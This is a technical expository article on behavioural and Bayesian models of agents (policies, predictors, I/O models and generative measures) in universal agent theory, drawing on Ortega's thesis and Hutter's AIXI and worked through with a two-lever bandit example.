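# Input, output and I/O models of an agent: behavioural models and Bayesian mixtures in universal agent theory

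## Agents, environments and the histories they produce

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that receives symbols from its surroundings and sends symbols back. Two probability models describe its behaviour from the outside. The output model, or policy, gives the probability of each action the agent might take next. The input model, or predictor, gives the probability the agent assigns to each observation that might come next. Together they form an I/O model, which gives a probability for every possible sequence of actions and observations. Designers of learning agents usually derive these models from a Bayesian mixture, a weighted collection of hypotheses about the environment, the right policy or both. The derivation is standard when the agent is uncertain only about its environment. Theories of universal agents (agents meant to cope with any computable environment)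 differ over how to do it when the agent is also uncertain about its own policy.

Pedro Ortega set out this vocabulary in his 2010 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*. He traced the formal study of such systems to cybernetics, particularly a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. His more immediate source was Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Hutter combined decision theory, which picks the best action when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts a sequence when the probabilities are unknown. The resulting agent, AIXI, plans with a mixture over all computable environments, and no computer can run it. Ortega recalls in his preface that he first took AIXI for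 the optimal solution to artificial intelligence, but then found that the scaled-down versions either worked only in narrow domains or solved only toy problems.

### Taking turns

Ortega defines a system broadly, as anything with an observable stream of inputs and outputs, such as a calculator, a human cell, an animal or a robot. The theory describes a system only by the statistics of its inputs and outputs, and leaves out physical details such as a robot's gears and currents.

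An agent and its environment exchange symbols from two finite sets, one of actions and one of observations. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call the pair an interface and require at least two elements in each set. With only one element in a set, the agent would either have no choice of action or learn nothing from its observations. Using finite sets is a restriction, since a navigation device may need continuous inputs to work robustly. Ortega accepts it because he thinks the core problems of agent design already arise in the finite case.

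In each turn t of the interaction, the agent produces an action, aₜ, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment then produces an observation, oₜ, which may depend on everything so far, including aₜ. Both systems register each action and observation as it is produced. The resulting string, a₁o₁a₂o₂…, is the interaction history, or h for short. When the agent has acted but the environment has not yet responded, the string is ha.

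A heating controller might have the actions "on" and "off" and the observations "cold" and "warm". After three turns, the history might be "on, cold, on, warm, off, warm". The controller's next action may depend on all six symbols and their order.

The set-up is general because what happens next can depend on the whole past. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use essentially the same protocol for universal agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They note that it includes as a special case the Markov decision process, the standard model in which only the current state matters for what comes next. The drawback is that the number of possible histories is very large. With two actions and two observations, there are 4ᵗ histories of t turns.

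Some details of the protocol are matters of convenience. Abel and colleagues let the agent move first and say that the choice doesn't matter. Ortega's thesis stops every interaction at a horizon of T turns, while other authors let it run forever. Authors also represent rewards differently. Hutter splits each input into a regular part and a "credit", and Meulemans and colleagues likewise call each pair of observation and reward a percept. Ortega's basic set-up has no separate reward signal and instead uses a utility function over whole histories to express what the designer wants.

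The timing may matter more, since tennis players, for example, act without waiting for each other. Ortega says that many other protocols can be translated into strict turns, but concedes that he does not know whether the theory would change much under a different one. The later *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) loosens the timing a little. The agent and the world write into one shared stream of symbols, and a rule called a gate determines who writes next. An action is then an unbroken block of the agent's symbols, of any length, so the agent and the world still take turns, but in blocks.

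### The environment as a second system

The protocol so far is symmetric between agent and environment. The environment's inputs are the agent's actions, and its outputs are the agent's observations. Abel and colleagues state formally that swapping the two sets of symbols turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write on tapes. Each machine reads the tape that the other writes on, and each has a working tape that the other cannot read. Hutter notes the "nice symmetry" of this arrangement but deliberately breaks it by letting credit flow only from the environment to the agent, because humans will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. Ortega's thesis treats the distinction between agent and environment as a convention,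 under which the agent is the system that the designer builds and the environment is the system that the agent has to control.

An agent's input model is formally the same kind of object as an environment's output model. Both assign probabilities to the next observation for every history and action. The input model describes what the agent expects, while the output model describes how the environment in fact behaves, so their probabilities may differ.

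### Five ideas from probability

*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. For events A and B,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

When two fair coins are tossed, the chance of two heads is 1/4. Given that at least one coin shows heads, three equally likely outcomes remain, so the chance of two heads rises to 1/3.

The formula divides by zero when B has probability zero. Ortega's models avoid this problem because the designer first states a conditional probability for every possible history, even those the agent would never bring about. The probabilities of whole histories then follow from these.

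The *chain rule* gives the probability of a history as the probability of its first symbol, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. If a heating controller starts with "on" with probability 4/5, and the room reads "warm" after "on" with probability 1/2, then the history "on, warm" has probability 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5.

In an interaction the factors come from two places. Write P for the agent's probabilities and Q for the environment's. The probability of a history of two turns is then

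G(a₁o₁a₂o₂) = P(a₁) × Q(o₁ | a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁o₁) × Q(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂),

and longer histories continue the pattern. Ortega calls G the generative measure. It is the law that actually governs the exchange, and a designer would need it to work out how well the agent will really do. Usually the designer does not know Q, and so does not know G.

*Bayes' rule* says how evidence changes the probabilities of competing hypotheses. Multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that it gave to the evidence, then rescale the results so that they sum to one:

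P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D).

A box holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and tosses it, and it lands heads. The prior times the likelihood is 1/2 × 1 for the two-headed coin and 1/2 × 1/2 for the fair coin, so the posterior probability of the two-headed coin is 2/3. A second head raises it to 4/5. A tail on any toss would reduce it to zero permanently.

A *mixture* is a weighted average of probability models. In the two-coin example, one model always gives heads probability 1, the other always gives it probability 1/2, and each starts with weight 1/2. Before the first toss, the mixture gives heads probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. After one head, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. The mixture learns because its weights change, even though the two models stay fixed.

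*Relative entropy*, or KL divergence, measures how far a predictor is from the truth. For a true distribution P and a predictor Q (here any two distributions, not an agent and its environment) it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

summed over all outcomes x. With logarithms to base 2, the result is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the outcomes with a code built for the wrong distribution. Take a fair coin and a predictor that gives heads 3/4. The divergence is about 0.21 bits per toss. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not a distance in the ordinary sense: exchange the coin and the predictor and the figure is about 0.19. If the predictor rules out something that can in fact happen, the divergence is infinite. Someone certain that the fair coin has two heads is in that position.

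### Propensities and plausibilities

These examples contain two kinds of probability. The controller's 4/5 probability of switching on describes how a symbol is produced, and Ortega calls this kind a propensity. The 3/4 probability that the mixture gives to heads is a plausibility, or degree of belief. The coin itself lands heads either half the time or every time, not three-quarters of the time.

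An agent's output model consists of propensities, and its input model consists of plausibilities. The environment's output model also consists of propensities. Since both kinds of number obey the same axioms, an I/O model can multiply them together with the chain rule, and the algebra doesn't distinguish them. A plausibility can be inaccurate, because it can be compared with the environment's propensity, and relative entropy measures the difference. The agent's propensities can't be inaccurate in this sense, although a policy that picks "on" with probability 4/5 may still be a poor policy.

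A probability distribution over environments may mean that the environment is truly random, or that it is deterministic but the designer does not know which one it is. Hutter says that this distinction does not matter for his calculations, because the formulas are the same in both cases. He considers only uncertainty about the environment. Ortega argues that the distinction becomes important when an agent holds beliefs about its own policy, because its past actions are then interventions, meaning values that the agent set itself and that therefore provide no evidence about the hidden facts.

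### Two levels of description

Ortega describes agents at two levels. The behavioural level specifies the probabilities of the next symbol directly. The belief level adds a hidden parameter, θ, whose values label the hypotheses, and a prior probability for each value.

| | Behavioural level | Belief level |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Output model: probability of each next action, given the history | Bayesian output model: a prior over θ, and one output model for each θ |
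| Input | Input model: probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action | Bayesian input model: a prior over θ, and one input model for each θ |
| I/O | I/O model: an output model and an input model together | Bayesian I/O model: a prior over θ, and one I/O model for each θ |

Only the behavioural level specifies what the agent will do and expect at a given moment. Designers use the belief level because an adaptive agent's behaviour is hard to write out directly. Ortega compares this approach to writing a program in a high-level language and then compiling it into machine code. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) makes the same comparison, describing a belief model that "compiles into an actual prediction model".

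A coin of unknown bias shows what compiling amounts to. After k heads in n tosses, one well-known predictor gives the next head the probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Ortega's thesis uses the rule of succession as its first example of a predictor that learns. After k heads in n tosses of a coin, the rule predicts heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2). This probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one head, 3/4 after two in a row and 4/5 after three. The formula is a behavioural model because it computes a probability from past tosses without a hidden parameter. The same predictor can also be described at the belief level, where θ is the coin's bias. This description treats all biases between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand and averages their predictions using their posterior weights. The average is exactly (k + 1) / (n + 2).

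The comparison with a compiler fits input models well, but it fits output models, and I/O models generally, somewhat less well. For these, the designer must first decide whether the agent's own past actions count as evidence about θ, and the same belief model can produce different agents depending on that decision.

### Two levers

A small example is enough to bring out most of these differences. An agent faces two levers, L and R. In each turn it pulls one of them and observes either 1, a win, or 0, a loss. There are two possible worlds:

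- In world 1, L wins with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4.
- In world 2, L wins with probability 1/4 and R with probability 3/4.

Each world has prior probability 1/2. The world is settled before the first pull and doesn't change, and the agent never observes it directly. Within a world, the chance of a win depends only on the lever pulled in that turn. The hidden parameter θ is the number of the world, 1 or 2.

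Even here, a full description at the behavioural level is unwieldy. Over ten turns, the agent may have to act after any of 349,525 different histories. An output model needs a probability for L after each history, and an input model needs twice as many entries, one for each lever after each history. At the belief level, five numbers describe the agent's uncertainty about its environment: one prior probability and four chances of winning.

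## The output model: how the agent chooses its actions

An output model gives a probability P(aₜ | h) to each action aₜ after each history h, and the probabilities after any given history sum to one. In the two-lever example, suppose an agent starts by pulling L or R, each with probability 1/2, and from then on repeats its last pull after a win and switches levers after a loss. This rule is a complete output model because it gives the probabilities for the first pull, and the last turn of any later history determines the next pull.

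Terminology varies slightly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) mostly uses "agent" and "policy" interchangeably for a function from histories to action probabilities. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls such a function an agent and reserves "policy" for a function of the latest observation alone. The lever agent has no policy in this narrower sense, because its next action depends on which lever it pulled as well as whether it won.

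### The decision tree

Ortega draws an output model as a tree. For the levers, the tree starts at a square node, where the agent acts. Two branches, L and R, leave this node, each with probability 1/2. Each leads to a round node, where the environment responds with 1 or 0. The branches for these responses have no probabilities because the output model doesn't cover them. They lead to four new square nodes, one for each history of one turn. At the square node after "L, 1", branch L has probability 1 and branch R has probability 0; after "L, 0", these probabilities are swapped. A tree of two turns has five square nodes and ends in 16 leaves, one for each complete history.

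Many square nodes may be interchangeable. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) groups histories together when the agent would respond the same way to every possible sequence of later observations. However long the interaction lasts, the lever agent needs only three groups: the empty history, the histories after which it pulls L, and those after which it pulls R.

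The agent will never reach some nodes. It never abandons a winning lever, so the history "L, 1, R, 1" has probability zero in every environment. The output model still needs an entry for this history. R has just won, so under the rule the agent pulls R again. Alexander and colleagues follow Shane Legg and Hutter in requiring these entries, because the convention simplifies many definitions.

The entries are also useful when something other than the policy picks some of the actions. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a learning agent hands control to a trusted mentor at random moments and whenever the reward it expects falls too low. When the agent's policy resumes, the history may contain actions that this policy would never have taken. Without an entry for such a history, the next action would be undefined.

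As long as the agent picks all its own actions, though, these entries make no difference to what happens. Alexander and colleagues therefore treat two agents as equivalent if the same histories are possible for both and they act the same way after each one. For example, a second lever agent might follow the same rule as the first, except that it pulls L forever if its history shows that it has left a winning lever. The two agents are equivalent and behave the same way in every environment.

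### From single choices to strings of actions

Multiplying the entries along a path gives the probability of a whole string of actions, for a given string of observations:

P(a₁…aₜ ‖ o₁…oₜ₋₁) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁o₁) × … × P(aₜ | a₁o₁…aₜ₋₁oₜ₋₁).

This is the probability that the agent would take these actions if someone fed it these observations one at a time. (The double bar is unrelated to the one in relative entropy.) If the observations are 1 and then 0, the lever agent pulls L, L, R with probability 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/2. It pulls R, R, L with the same probability, and no other string of three pulls is possible.

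The double-bar product looks like an ordinary conditional probability but can have a different value. In world 1, where L is the better lever, the lever agent's first pull gives "L, 1" with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and "R, 1" with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The ordinary conditional probability that the agent pulled L, given that the first pull won, is therefore 3/4. In world 2 it is 1/4. The product is 1/2 in both worlds, because the agent chose its first lever with that probability before it had seen anything. The ordinary conditional probability depends on the environment because it uses a later observation to infer an earlier action, whereas the product depends only on the agent.

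The output model is chronological, meaning that the probability of the agent's first t actions depends on its first t − 1 observations and on none after them. In Leike's version of this condition for environments, if two strings of actions agree up to turn t, the environment must give the same probabilities to everything the agent perceives up to turn t. The observations to the right of the double bar are hypothetical inputs. Baltieri and colleagues also describe agents by how they would act under possible future observations, and add that this "does not mean that the agent observes the future".

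Notation has caused some confusion. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) avoided the conditional bar because it "destroys the chronological order", and wrote the symbols in the order they occur. He later called his environment models "chronological conditional semimeasures" (a semimeasure is like a probability distribution whose total may be less than one). Leike objects to "conditional" and prefers "contextual", because an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts from which one could compute a conditional probability. Ortega writes the agent's product with a single bar, so readers of his thesis have to check the formula to see which kind of conditioning he means.

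The double bar is also standard in information theory, where the same structure appears whenever a sender gets feedback from a receiver. It is called causal conditioning there, and *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013) credits it to Kramer. The definition includes a delay, which is one for an agent's product, because an action can respond only to observations from earlier turns, and zero for an environment's product, because an observation can respond to the action just taken.

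Dividing the product for t actions by the product for t − 1 actions gives the entry P(aₜ | h), unless the agent's own earlier choices have probability zero, in which case the division is 0/0. *To Feed or Not to Feed Back* (2010) states the corresponding restriction for communication channels. The output model therefore contains slightly more information than its products, because it also specifies what the agent would do at nodes it can't reach by itself.

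### Deterministic functions and Kuhn's theorem

A deterministic agent puts probability 1 on a single action at every square node. Ortega calls this map from histories to actions a behavioural function. With two levers and five square nodes, there are 2⁵ = 32 behavioural functions over two turns. We can build a stochastic agent by drawing one of these functions at random before the first turn and following it throughout. The lever agent behaves as if it tossed a fair coin to choose between "start with L, then stay after a win and switch after a loss" and the same rule starting with R.

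Game theorists call these two ways of randomising behaviour strategies and mixed strategies. A behaviour strategy draws an action afresh at each decision point, as an output model does, while a mixed strategy draws a complete plan in advance. Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem, as Bonanno (2015) states it in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, is that in games with perfect recall every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that gives the same probabilities to all final outcomes. Perfect recall means that players never forget what they have done or learned. An output model meets this condition because each choice may depend on the full history.

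An output model can be turned into a mixed strategy if the agent draws an action for every square node before the interaction starts, independently and with that node's probabilities. The drawn actions form a behavioural function. Following this function gives each history the same probability as drawing each action when its node is reached, because no history passes through the same node twice. *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback* uses a similar method to represent any causally conditioned distribution by random draws and deterministic functions.

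The other direction takes more care. Give each behavioural function π a weight w(π), its probability of being the one drawn. The matching output model is

P(a | h) = (total weight of functions that take every action in ha) / (total weight of functions that take every action in h),

where each function receives the observations in h. Suppose that the agent draws between "always L" and "always R" with equal weights. Its first pull is L with probability 1/2. If it pulls L, only "always L" remains, so the formula gives L probability 1 from then on. The output model is to choose at random once and then repeat the first pull. Drawing a new function in every turn would be quite different: two pulls of L would then have probability 1/4 instead of 1/2.

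The same example shows why memory matters. An agent that forgets its first pull, and doesn't know which turn it is in, must use the same probability p for L both times. It pulls L, L with probability p² and R, R with probability (1 − p)². No value of p makes both equal to 1/2, so the agent can't reproduce the mixed strategy by randomising at each turn. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) extends the theorem to players who have perfect recall but may be unaware of some of the moves available.

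Alexander and colleagues prove a version of this result for universal agents. They start with any finite list of agents, which may themselves be stochastic, and draw one by lot to act for the whole interaction. An agent in their theory is a mathematical function with no internal memory in which to store the result of the draw. They show that a single function of the history nevertheless behaves in the same way, using the formula above with each agent's double-bar product in place of the simple yes-or-no test. Where the formula would divide by zero, they make all actions equally likely. In every environment where the agents' expected total rewards exist, the combined agent's expected total reward is the weighted average of theirs. (The weights can also be read as the agent's beliefs about its own policy, which raises separate problems.)

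A stochastic output model's expected utility is an average over the behavioural functions it draws from, so it can't exceed that of the best one. Ortega therefore notes that a designer who maximises expected utility can always choose a deterministic model. Any stochastic model that is also optimal mixes only deterministic models that are themselves optimal. He still keeps stochastic models in his framework, and the control rule he later proposes uses random draws to choose actions.

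### Coupling the agent to an environment

The agent's output model, P, gives the probabilities of actions, so the probability of a complete history also depends on the environment that supplies the observations. The generative measure G combines the action probabilities from P with the observation probabilities from the environment's output model, Q. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010), the agent and the environment also have predictions about each other. G uses neither set of predictions, so an agent's expectations can influence what happens only through its actions.

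Collecting the agent's factors and the environment's factors separately gives

G(a₁o₁…aₜoₜ) = P(a₁…aₜ ‖ o₁…oₜ₋₁) × Q(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

*Directed Information* (2026), a monograph on information theory, describes the equivalent formula for communication as the causal counterpart of the chain rule. The formula separates the factor the designer controls from the factor the designer may not know. Moving the agent to another environment changes only the second factor.

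In world 1, the history "L, 1, L, 0" has probability

G(L, 1, L, 0) = 1/2 × 3/4 × 1 × 1/4 = 3/32.

The agent contributes 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and the environment contributes 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. Eight of the 16 histories of two turns are possible for this agent:

| History | Agent's factor | Environment's factor in world 1 | G in world 1 | G in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, 1, L, 1 | 1/2 | 9/16 | 9/32 | 1/32 |
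| L, 1, L, 0 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/32 | 3/32 |
| L, 0, R, 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 9/32 |
| L, 0, R, 0 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/32 | 3/32 |
| R, 1, R, 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 9/32 |
| R, 1, R, 0 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/32 | 3/32 |
| R, 0, L, 1 | 1/2 | 9/16 | 9/32 | 1/32 |
| R, 0, L, 0 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/32 | 3/32 |

The rows that end in a win add up to 20/32, or 5/8, in both worlds, while the first pull wins with probability only 1/2. The agent has a 3/4 chance of staying if it is on the better lever and a 3/4 chance of switching if it is on the worse one, so it pulls the better lever with probability 3/4 on every turn after the first. Its chance of a win therefore stays at 5/8. An agent that knew which world it was in could win with probability 3/4.

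G describes only how this agent and this environment behave together. The lever agent never pulls R straight after winning with L, so histories drawn from G never show what the environment would do in that case. Baltieri and colleagues give an example in which this makes a large difference. Their environment has a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, the other holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. A model that covers holds of any length needs infinitely many states, since each further reading can shift the probabilities for the bit. When they attach a controller that never holds more than twice before resetting, a model of the combined process needs only finitely many states. A compact model learned from such a process may therefore be useless for predicting the effect of a longer hold.

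### What the agent is trying to do

The lever agent wins more often than chance, but its output model does not show that it wants to win. The model only specifies that the agent repeats a pull after the symbol 1 and changes levers after the symbol 0. If 1 stood for an electric shock, the same probabilities would describe an agent that repeats whichever pull shocked it. If a designer valued every history equally, every output model would be optimal, including this one.

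One can infer preferences from behaviour by adding assumptions. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, require utilities to be real numbers, to add up over combined events, and to be higher for more probable events. These requirements imply that utility equals α log P + β, with α positive. But the third requirement assumes much of what one wants to find out. Under it, an action that a faulty motor produces half the time would count as fairly desirable. The formula also gives no finite utility to an action of probability zero, such as the lever agent leaving a winning lever.

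Ortega's thesis uses the more usual approach, Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. In this theory, an agent's purpose is a utility function over histories, and its actions serve that purpose if they maximise expected utility. Calculating expected utility requires probabilities for the observations that would follow each action, and the output model doesn't contain them.

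## The input model and the joint I/O model: what the agent expects

An input model assigns a probability P(oₜ | h, aₜ) to each observation that might follow a history h and an action aₜ. For every such h and aₜ, these probabilities sum to one. In the decision tree for the levers, they go on the branches that the output model left blank, those below the round nodes. A tree of two turns has ten round nodes: two for the first pull, and two after each of the four histories of one turn.

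If the lever agent expects world 1, its input model gives a win probability of 3/4 when the agent has just pulled L and 1/4 when it has just pulled R. "Expects" means only that the model contains these numbers. This model never learns, since L still has a 3/4 chance of winning after twenty straight losses, but the definition also allows probabilities that change with the history.

World 1's own output model is the same table of numbers as the agent's, but only a change to World 1's table affects how often a lever wins. Changing an entry in the agent's table affects only how accurate the agent's forecasts are.

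### The I/O model and the generative measure

An I/O model multiplies the entries of its output model and its input model along a path to give the probability of a history:

P(a₁o₁…aₜoₜ) = P(a₁) × P(o₁ | a₁) × … × P(aₜ | a₁o₁…aₜ₋₁oₜ₋₁) × P(oₜ | a₁o₁…aₜ₋₁oₜ₋₁aₜ).

In their paper on bounded rationality, Ortega and Braun instead define an I/O system as a single probability distribution over the whole stream of symbols. The two definitions are nearly equivalent, but the joint distribution can leave some expectations undefined. For example, it doesn't determine what the lever agent would expect from R after winning with L, because the agent never makes that switch. An agent needs that number to compare its options. In the thesis, Ortega avoids this problem by specifying the entries first.

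The generative measure G has the same action probabilities as P but takes its observation probabilities from the environment. If the lever agent expects world 1 but faces world 2, then

P(L, 1, L, 1) = 1/2 × 3/4 × 1 × 3/4 = 9/32,

G(L, 1, L, 1) = 1/2 × 1/4 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/32.

The agent overestimates its chance of two wins with L by a factor of nine, and it underestimates by the same factor its chance of losing with L and then winning with R.

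Ortega says that an agent "knows" its environment if its input model equals the environment's output model after every history and action. P and G are then identical. Such an agent can still predict individual observations wrongly. For example, an agent that knows world 1 loses a quarter of its pulls of L, and it can't tell in advance which ones.

P and G can also be identical when the agent does not know its environment. For example, suppose an agent always pulls L, expecting L to win with probability 3/4 and R never to win. In its environment, L does win with probability 3/4, but R always wins. P and G agree on every history because the agent is wrong only about R, which it never pulls. If the agent wants to win, this mistake also keeps it from pulling R, the better lever.

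### Giving a policy a purpose

Savage's theory describes a choice under uncertainty with states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be, a consequence is something the decision maker might end up with, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. In Ortega's example, someone who is late for work can either run or wait for a bus, which may be late or on time. Waiting leads to a different consequence in each state, while running gets the person to work on time but tired in both. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, the person ranks acts by expected utility, for some probability distribution over states and some utility function over consequences.

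To apply the theory to agents, Ortega takes a state to be a behavioural function of the environment, meaning a complete list of the observations it would return after each history and action. A consequence is a complete history. An act is the map that a deterministic agent induces from environment functions to histories, since fixing both the agent's function and the environment's function fixes everything that happens. For a single pull there are four environment functions. An agent that expects world 1 might weight them as follows:

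| Environment function | Probability | History if the agent pulls L | History if the agent pulls R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both levers win | 3/16 | L, 1 | R, 1 |
| Only L wins | 9/16 | L, 1 | R, 0 |
| Only R wins | 1/16 | L, 0 | R, 1 |
| Neither wins | 3/16 | L, 0 | R, 0 |

The rows in which L wins add up to 12/16, or 3/4, which is the input model's entry for a win with L. The rows in which R wins add up to 1/4. Over two turns the table would need 1,024 rows, one for each way of filling in the ten round nodes.

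Ortega's formula for P(oₜ | h, aₜ) adds up the prior probabilities of all environment functions that return oₜ after h and aₜ. This is correct if the environment's responses at different points in the tree are independent. Otherwise, the formula should sum over only the functions that agree with the observations already in h, then divide by the total prior probability of all functions that agree with those observations. For example, suppose an environment either always returns a win or always returns a loss, each with probability 1/2. After one win, another is certain, but the formula as printed would still give it probability 1/2.

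With the input model in place, the expected utility of a policy is

Σ P(h) U(h),

summed over all complete histories h. The designer holds the utility function U and the input model fixed and looks for the output model that makes the sum as large as possible, usually by working backwards from the last turn. An agent's purpose is then something definite. If U counts wins and the agent expects world 1, always pulling L serves that purpose best.

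However, the correspondence justifies less than Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, while Ortega assumes both. He says this is because Savage's axioms require infinitely many states. Another obstacle is that Savage's proof uses constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. No agent can perform a constant act under this mapping, because every history includes the environment's observations, and these differ from state to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions a weaker requirement by Gaifman and Liu, but it still needs two constant acts.

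The lever example shows why they are needed. Suppose one agent expects world 1 and assigns utility 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. For a single pull, its expected utility is 3/4 for L and 1/4 for R. A second agent expects world 2 and assigns utility 3 to a win with L, 1/3 to a win with R, and 0 to any loss. Its expected utility is also 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 for L and 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 for R. The two agents assign the same value to every policy, so a complete list of their preferences among policies would not reveal which world each one expects. In longer interactions too, the input model can be replaced by any other that rules out no additional observations, and every policy keeps its value if the utility of each history is multiplied by the old probability of its observations divided by the new one.

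In Savage's setting, a choice between two bets could separate these agents. The first bet gives the history "L, 1" in states where L wins and "L, 0" in states where L loses. The second gives "L, 1" in states where L loses and "L, 0" in states where L wins. The agent that expects world 1 would choose the first bet, and the agent that expects world 2 would choose the second. But no policy can produce "L, 1" in a state where L loses. A related difficulty affects Savage's theory in general. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the probabilities it yields are unique only relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant.

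This means that the formula can't extract an input model from an agent that someone else has built. A designer can still use the formula, since the designer chooses both the utility function and the input model.

### Subjective and true expected utility

Averaging U under P gives an agent's subjective expected utility, while averaging it under G gives the true expected utility. The two are equal when the agent knows its environment. According to Ortega, little can be said about how they compare when it doesn't. The table gives the expected number of wins in two pulls for an agent that expects world 1 but faces world 2.

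| Policy | Subjective expected wins | True expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always L | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | 9/8 | 9/8 |
| Always R | 1/2 | 3/2 |

An agent that maximises subjective expected utility chooses the policy in the first row, which performs worst of the three. The stay-or-switch policy has a lower subjective value but wins more than twice as often as the chosen policy. Its subjective value happens to be correct, even though the agent assigns the wrong probability to half of the individual histories. The agent underestimates the value of the policy in the last row.

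The gap between subjective and true expected utility can't exceed the range of U multiplied by the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G give to any set of histories. For the agent that always pulls L, U ranges from 0 to 2, and the largest difference is 9/16 − 1/16 = 1/2, for the history with two wins. The bound is therefore 1, which equals the actual gap of 3/2 − 1/2. The bound helps little in practice if the designer doesn't know G. Ortega calls rational agents "somewhat fragile" for this reason, and this is why he replaces a single fixed expectation with a mixture.

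### Can anyone see what an agent expects?

Ortega places the input model at the behavioural level, next to the policy. But he also calls the output model the minimal statistical description of a system's behaviour and says it contains everything needed to characterise that behaviour. This raises the question of what the input model adds.

Two agents, a win-seeker and a loss-seeker, both always pull L. The win-seeker expects world 1 and wants wins, while the loss-seeker expects world 2, where L usually loses, and wants losses. Both maximise their expected utility. In any given environment they produce histories with the same probabilities, because G contains no entry from either input model. Unusual sequences of observations wouldn't distinguish them either, since their output models agree at every node of the tree.

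McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, accept this consequence from the start. They identify a system's observable behaviour with its policy and ask which beliefs and goals an observer could consistently attribute to it. They represent belief and goal together as an imagined environment with a success signal that the system can't see. An environment fits a policy if the policy maximises the chance of at least one success in it. Every policy fits at least one such environment, and usually many. A deterministic policy is the unique optimum in some imagined environment, such as one where any deviation permanently rules out success. One could therefore say that an agent that always pulls L believes a single pull of R would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such explanations will rarely be useful, but their framework doesn't yet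 rank one attribution above another.

These attributed beliefs needn't be accurate. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state), likewise require an agent's beliefs and goals to be consistent, which they distinguish from being correct. The gap between P and G illustrates this distinction, since the win-seeker is consistent in world 2 even though it usually loses there.

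More evidence can narrow the possibilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment if the agent is competent at a wide enough range of known multi-step goals. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. We have no such evidence about the lever agents, because each has a single policy and an unknown goal.

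Ortega gives two reasons for including the input model anyway. One is that an agent's purpose can't be stated without it. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because although the input model helps explain why a designer chose a policy, deleting it once the policy is fixed wouldn't change anything the environment receives.

### The information cost of interaction

Ortega's other reason is physical. He argues that every action and observation must change the agent's internal state, since otherwise the moments before and after it would be indistinguishable. He represents these changes as a binary tape to which the agent adds a codeword for each new symbol, chosen so that the whole history can always be decoded. The code that keeps the tape shortest on average gives a symbol of probability p a codeword of −log₂ p bits. (A codeword must have a whole number of bits, but coding long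 blocks of symbols together gets as close to this average as one likes.) Any such code therefore has probabilities built into it. For instance, a one-bit codeword suits a symbol of probability 1/2.

Bits then translate into energy. Ortega imagines a gas molecule in a box, with a piston that squeezes it into a fraction p of the original volume. At constant temperature the work required is proportional to −log p. Recording a history h therefore costs

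−γ log₂ P(h),

where γ is the energy needed per bit. Its value depends on the device, and is larger for one that stores a bit by opening a door than for one that moves a molecule.

On this account the win-seeker and the loss-seeker differ physically. Both are certain to pull L, so recording the action takes no bits. Recording a win takes −log₂ 3/4, or about 0.42 bits, for the win-seeker and 2 bits for the loss-seeker. In world 1 the win-seeker's tape grows by about 0.81 bits per turn on average and the loss-seeker's by about 1.60. The difference of 0.79 bits is the relative entropy between the true win and loss probabilities and those the loss-seeker expects. Someone who could measure the two tapes could soon tell the agents apart.

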